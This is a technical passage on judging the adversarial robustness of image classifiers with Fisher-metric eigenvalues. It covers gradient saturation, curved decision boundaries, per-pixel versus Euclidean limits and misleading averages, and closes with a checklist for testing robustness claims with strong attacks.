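The metric could not have been used to detect this problem, because it is computed from the same derivatives that the attacks use. When neurons saturate, those derivatives shrink, so the eigenvalues become small and gradient attacks fail. The small eigenvalues therefore add no independent evidence of robustness beyond the failed attacks.

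### Steps of finite length

Even without saturation, the most sensitive direction can change as the input moves. Suppose a two-class network has the logit gap x₁x₂, a smooth version of XOR, so it predicts class 1 when the two inputs have the same sign. At the point (0.3, 0.2), the nearest boundary is 0.2 away. A straight step along the top eigenvector, with the sign that reduces the gap, crosses one boundary after 0.24 and a second after 0.54, where the prediction returns to class 1. An attack of length 0.6 in this direction therefore fails, although one of length 0.3 succeeds.

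The two-step attack by Tron and colleagues corrects for some of this turning by recomputing the metric after the first step. The lengths of the two steps add up to the attacker's limit, so the combined perturbation can't exceed it. If the first step covers 60 percent of the total length, the attack needs a total length of at least 0.229 to succeed in the example, compared with 0.240 for a single step. Apart from very long attacks, only those with a length between these two values benefit from the recomputation.

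Tron and colleagues found similarly small gains from a second attack step on a network with eight hidden neurons that they trained on XOR. They attacked 5,000 random points with perturbations of length up to 0.5, using 60 percent of the total length for the first step. The second step raised the share of fooled points by at most about half a percentage point over the whole square and almost one point near the centre, where the most sensitive direction turns fastest.

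With two classes, the top eigenvector is parallel to the gradient of the logit gap, so the two-step attack on XOR is the same as two ordinary gradient steps of fixed length. Tron and colleagues compared the two-step attack only with the one-step version. Their experiment supports recomputing the direction between steps but doesn't show that the metric improves on an ordinary attack with many gradient steps.

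### Curved decision boundaries

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* measured how quickly a linear approximation fails on real images. It compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, an optimiser searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the prediction, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on, up to 50 perturbations.

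The table shows how many of the 100 images had a first or tenth perturbation within a given length. These counts come from dividing the published accuracies by each network's accuracy on clean images.

| Length | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
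| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In a linear classifier with ten classes, an exact search would exhaust the sensitive directions in nine steps, so no tenth perturbation perpendicular to the first nine could change the prediction, whatever its length. In the ordinary ResNet-50, a tenth perturbation of length 0.25 or less changed the prediction for 89 images. A length of 0.25 is a typical change of about one brightness level out of 255 in each pixel value. Unless the search was far from exact, the network must be noticeably nonlinear within that distance.

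The study also measured the curvature of the boundaries near 50 of the images, in networks with a smooth activation function. At every point it examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter and farther from the images, and the training method mattered more than the architecture. A metric computed at the image may therefore stay accurate over a longer distance in an adversarially trained network, but this is untested because the study did not compute metrics.

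An older formula, simpler than the study's, also gives the curvature. Let g be the gradient of the logit gap at a boundary point, n the unit vector along g, and H the matrix of second derivatives. With P = I − nnᵀ, the curvatures are, up to sign, the eigenvalues of PHP/‖g‖, leaving out the zero eigenvalue along n. The errors that the study reports for this formula on spheres are exactly those that result from counting the extra zero as a curvature. For example, on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, nine correct values of 1 and one extra 0 give an average error of 0.1, which is the published figure.

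### Limits on the change per pixel

Many robustness tests limit how much each pixel can change, and under that limit a Euclidean eigenvalue can rank networks in the wrong order. If every pixel can change by up to ε, the logit gap changes, to first order, by at most ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gap's gradient and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If g has n entries and Euclidean length 1, this sum can be anywhere from 1 to √n, depending on how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels.

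Two hypothetical networks classify CIFAR-10 images, each of which has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. Both networks have a logit gap of 2 between the top two classes, and each spreads its gradient evenly over the pixel values it uses.

| Network | Gradient length | Pixel values used | Top Fisher eigenvalue | Euclidean distance to boundary | Change per pixel needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
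| A | 2 | 30 | 0.42 | 1 | 47/255 |
| B | 1 | 3,072 | 0.105 | 2 | 9/255 |

Network B has the smaller eigenvalue and is harder to attack when the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited, but it is about five times easier to attack when the change to each pixel is limited. Dividing the gap by the gradient's L1 norm, ‖g‖₁, instead of its Euclidean length accounts for the per-pixel limit. Unlike the top eigenvalue, this ratio also stays the same if someone enlarges the images by copying pixels and the network averages the copies.

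Nayebi and Ganguli use the same formula to suggest a second source of robustness. Their saturated networks had a few large weights and many near zero, which makes the sum of absolute values small for a given Euclidean length. They simulated linear classifiers with two perpendicular weight vectors of length one. Weights distributed this way raised the change per pixel needed to switch the class by almost 40 percent compared with Gaussian weights, relative to the input's average pixel size. The squared length of the gap's gradient is 2 in all these classifiers, so the Euclidean eigenvalue would not show the difference.

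In the CIFAR-10 comparison of four networks by Zhang and colleagues, the vision transformer had the second-smallest mean eigenvalue but was the easiest to fool with PGD. The choice of norm may be part of the reason, because PGD limited the change to each pixel, while the eigenvalues measure sensitivity to perturbations of a fixed Euclidean length. PGD's perturbations were also far too large for the metric to be accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the norm from the effect of perturbation size.

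### Averages that depend on a few images

Zhang and colleagues report a mean reciprocal eigenvalue of 97,686 for VGG16. This is a warning sign of saturation, because a single image can make the mean that large. In a sample of 500 images, one with an eigenvalue of 2 × 10⁻⁸ would be enough. An image has that eigenvalue when its logit gap is about 18, if the gradient of the gap has length one. In that case, doubling the network's logits would raise the mean to about 10¹² without changing any predicted class.

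Elsewhere in the paper, VGG16 has a score of 1.04 on CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four architectures. That network apparently was not trained on attacked images, unlike the one with the score of 97,686. If so, adversarial training raised the score about 94,000-fold, while PGD's success rate fell only from 77 to 56 percent.

Medians avoid this problem. With an odd number of images, the median of the reciprocals is exactly the reciprocal of the median eigenvalue, so the two medians can't rank networks differently. But a median can hide a minority of very sensitive images, so the 90th percentile of the eigenvalues is worth reporting too.

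### A procedure for checking a small eigenvalue

1. **Report the logit metric and the margin beside the Fisher metric.** A tiny Fisher eigenvalue beside a large logit eigenvalue usually means that the network is confident, not that it is insensitive. For each wrong class, also divide the logit gap by the length of its gradient, using ‖g‖₁ if the limit is per pixel, and keep the smallest result.
2. **Normalise the logits.** Divide each network's logits by its median margin on a shared set of images and recompute the Fisher metric. Two networks that differ only in logit scale then have the same eigenvalues. Don't use a separate divisor for each image: with two classes, the eigenvalue would become 0.197 divided by the square of the estimated distance, and would add nothing to step 1.
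3. **Give medians and percentiles as well as means.** Count the images whose gradient is exactly zero and report them separately. Their reciprocal eigenvalues are infinite, and a program that adds a small constant to avoid this lets the constant determine the mean.
4. **Recompute the metric at several distances.** Suitable points are a quarter, half and all of the attack's length, both along the top eigenvector and towards an image of another class. If the eigenvalue rises by orders of magnitude, the original image lies in a flat region. Comparing the actual Kullback-Leibler divergence with ½ dxᵀG dx at each point shows how far the quadratic formula holds.
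5. **Run strong attacks, including some that use no gradients.** Start with AutoAttack, and add an attack that computes its gradients in a copy of the network with smaller gains or logits. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, tested an attack on ReLU networks that doesn't rely on gradient descent. It left accuracy similar to or significantly lower than PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack did. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes an attack that needs only the predicted class, so vanishing gradients can't stop it. Finally, remove the limit on the perturbation's size. Accuracy should then fall to zero, and if it doesn't, the attack is failing and its results at smaller sizes are not evidence of robustness.
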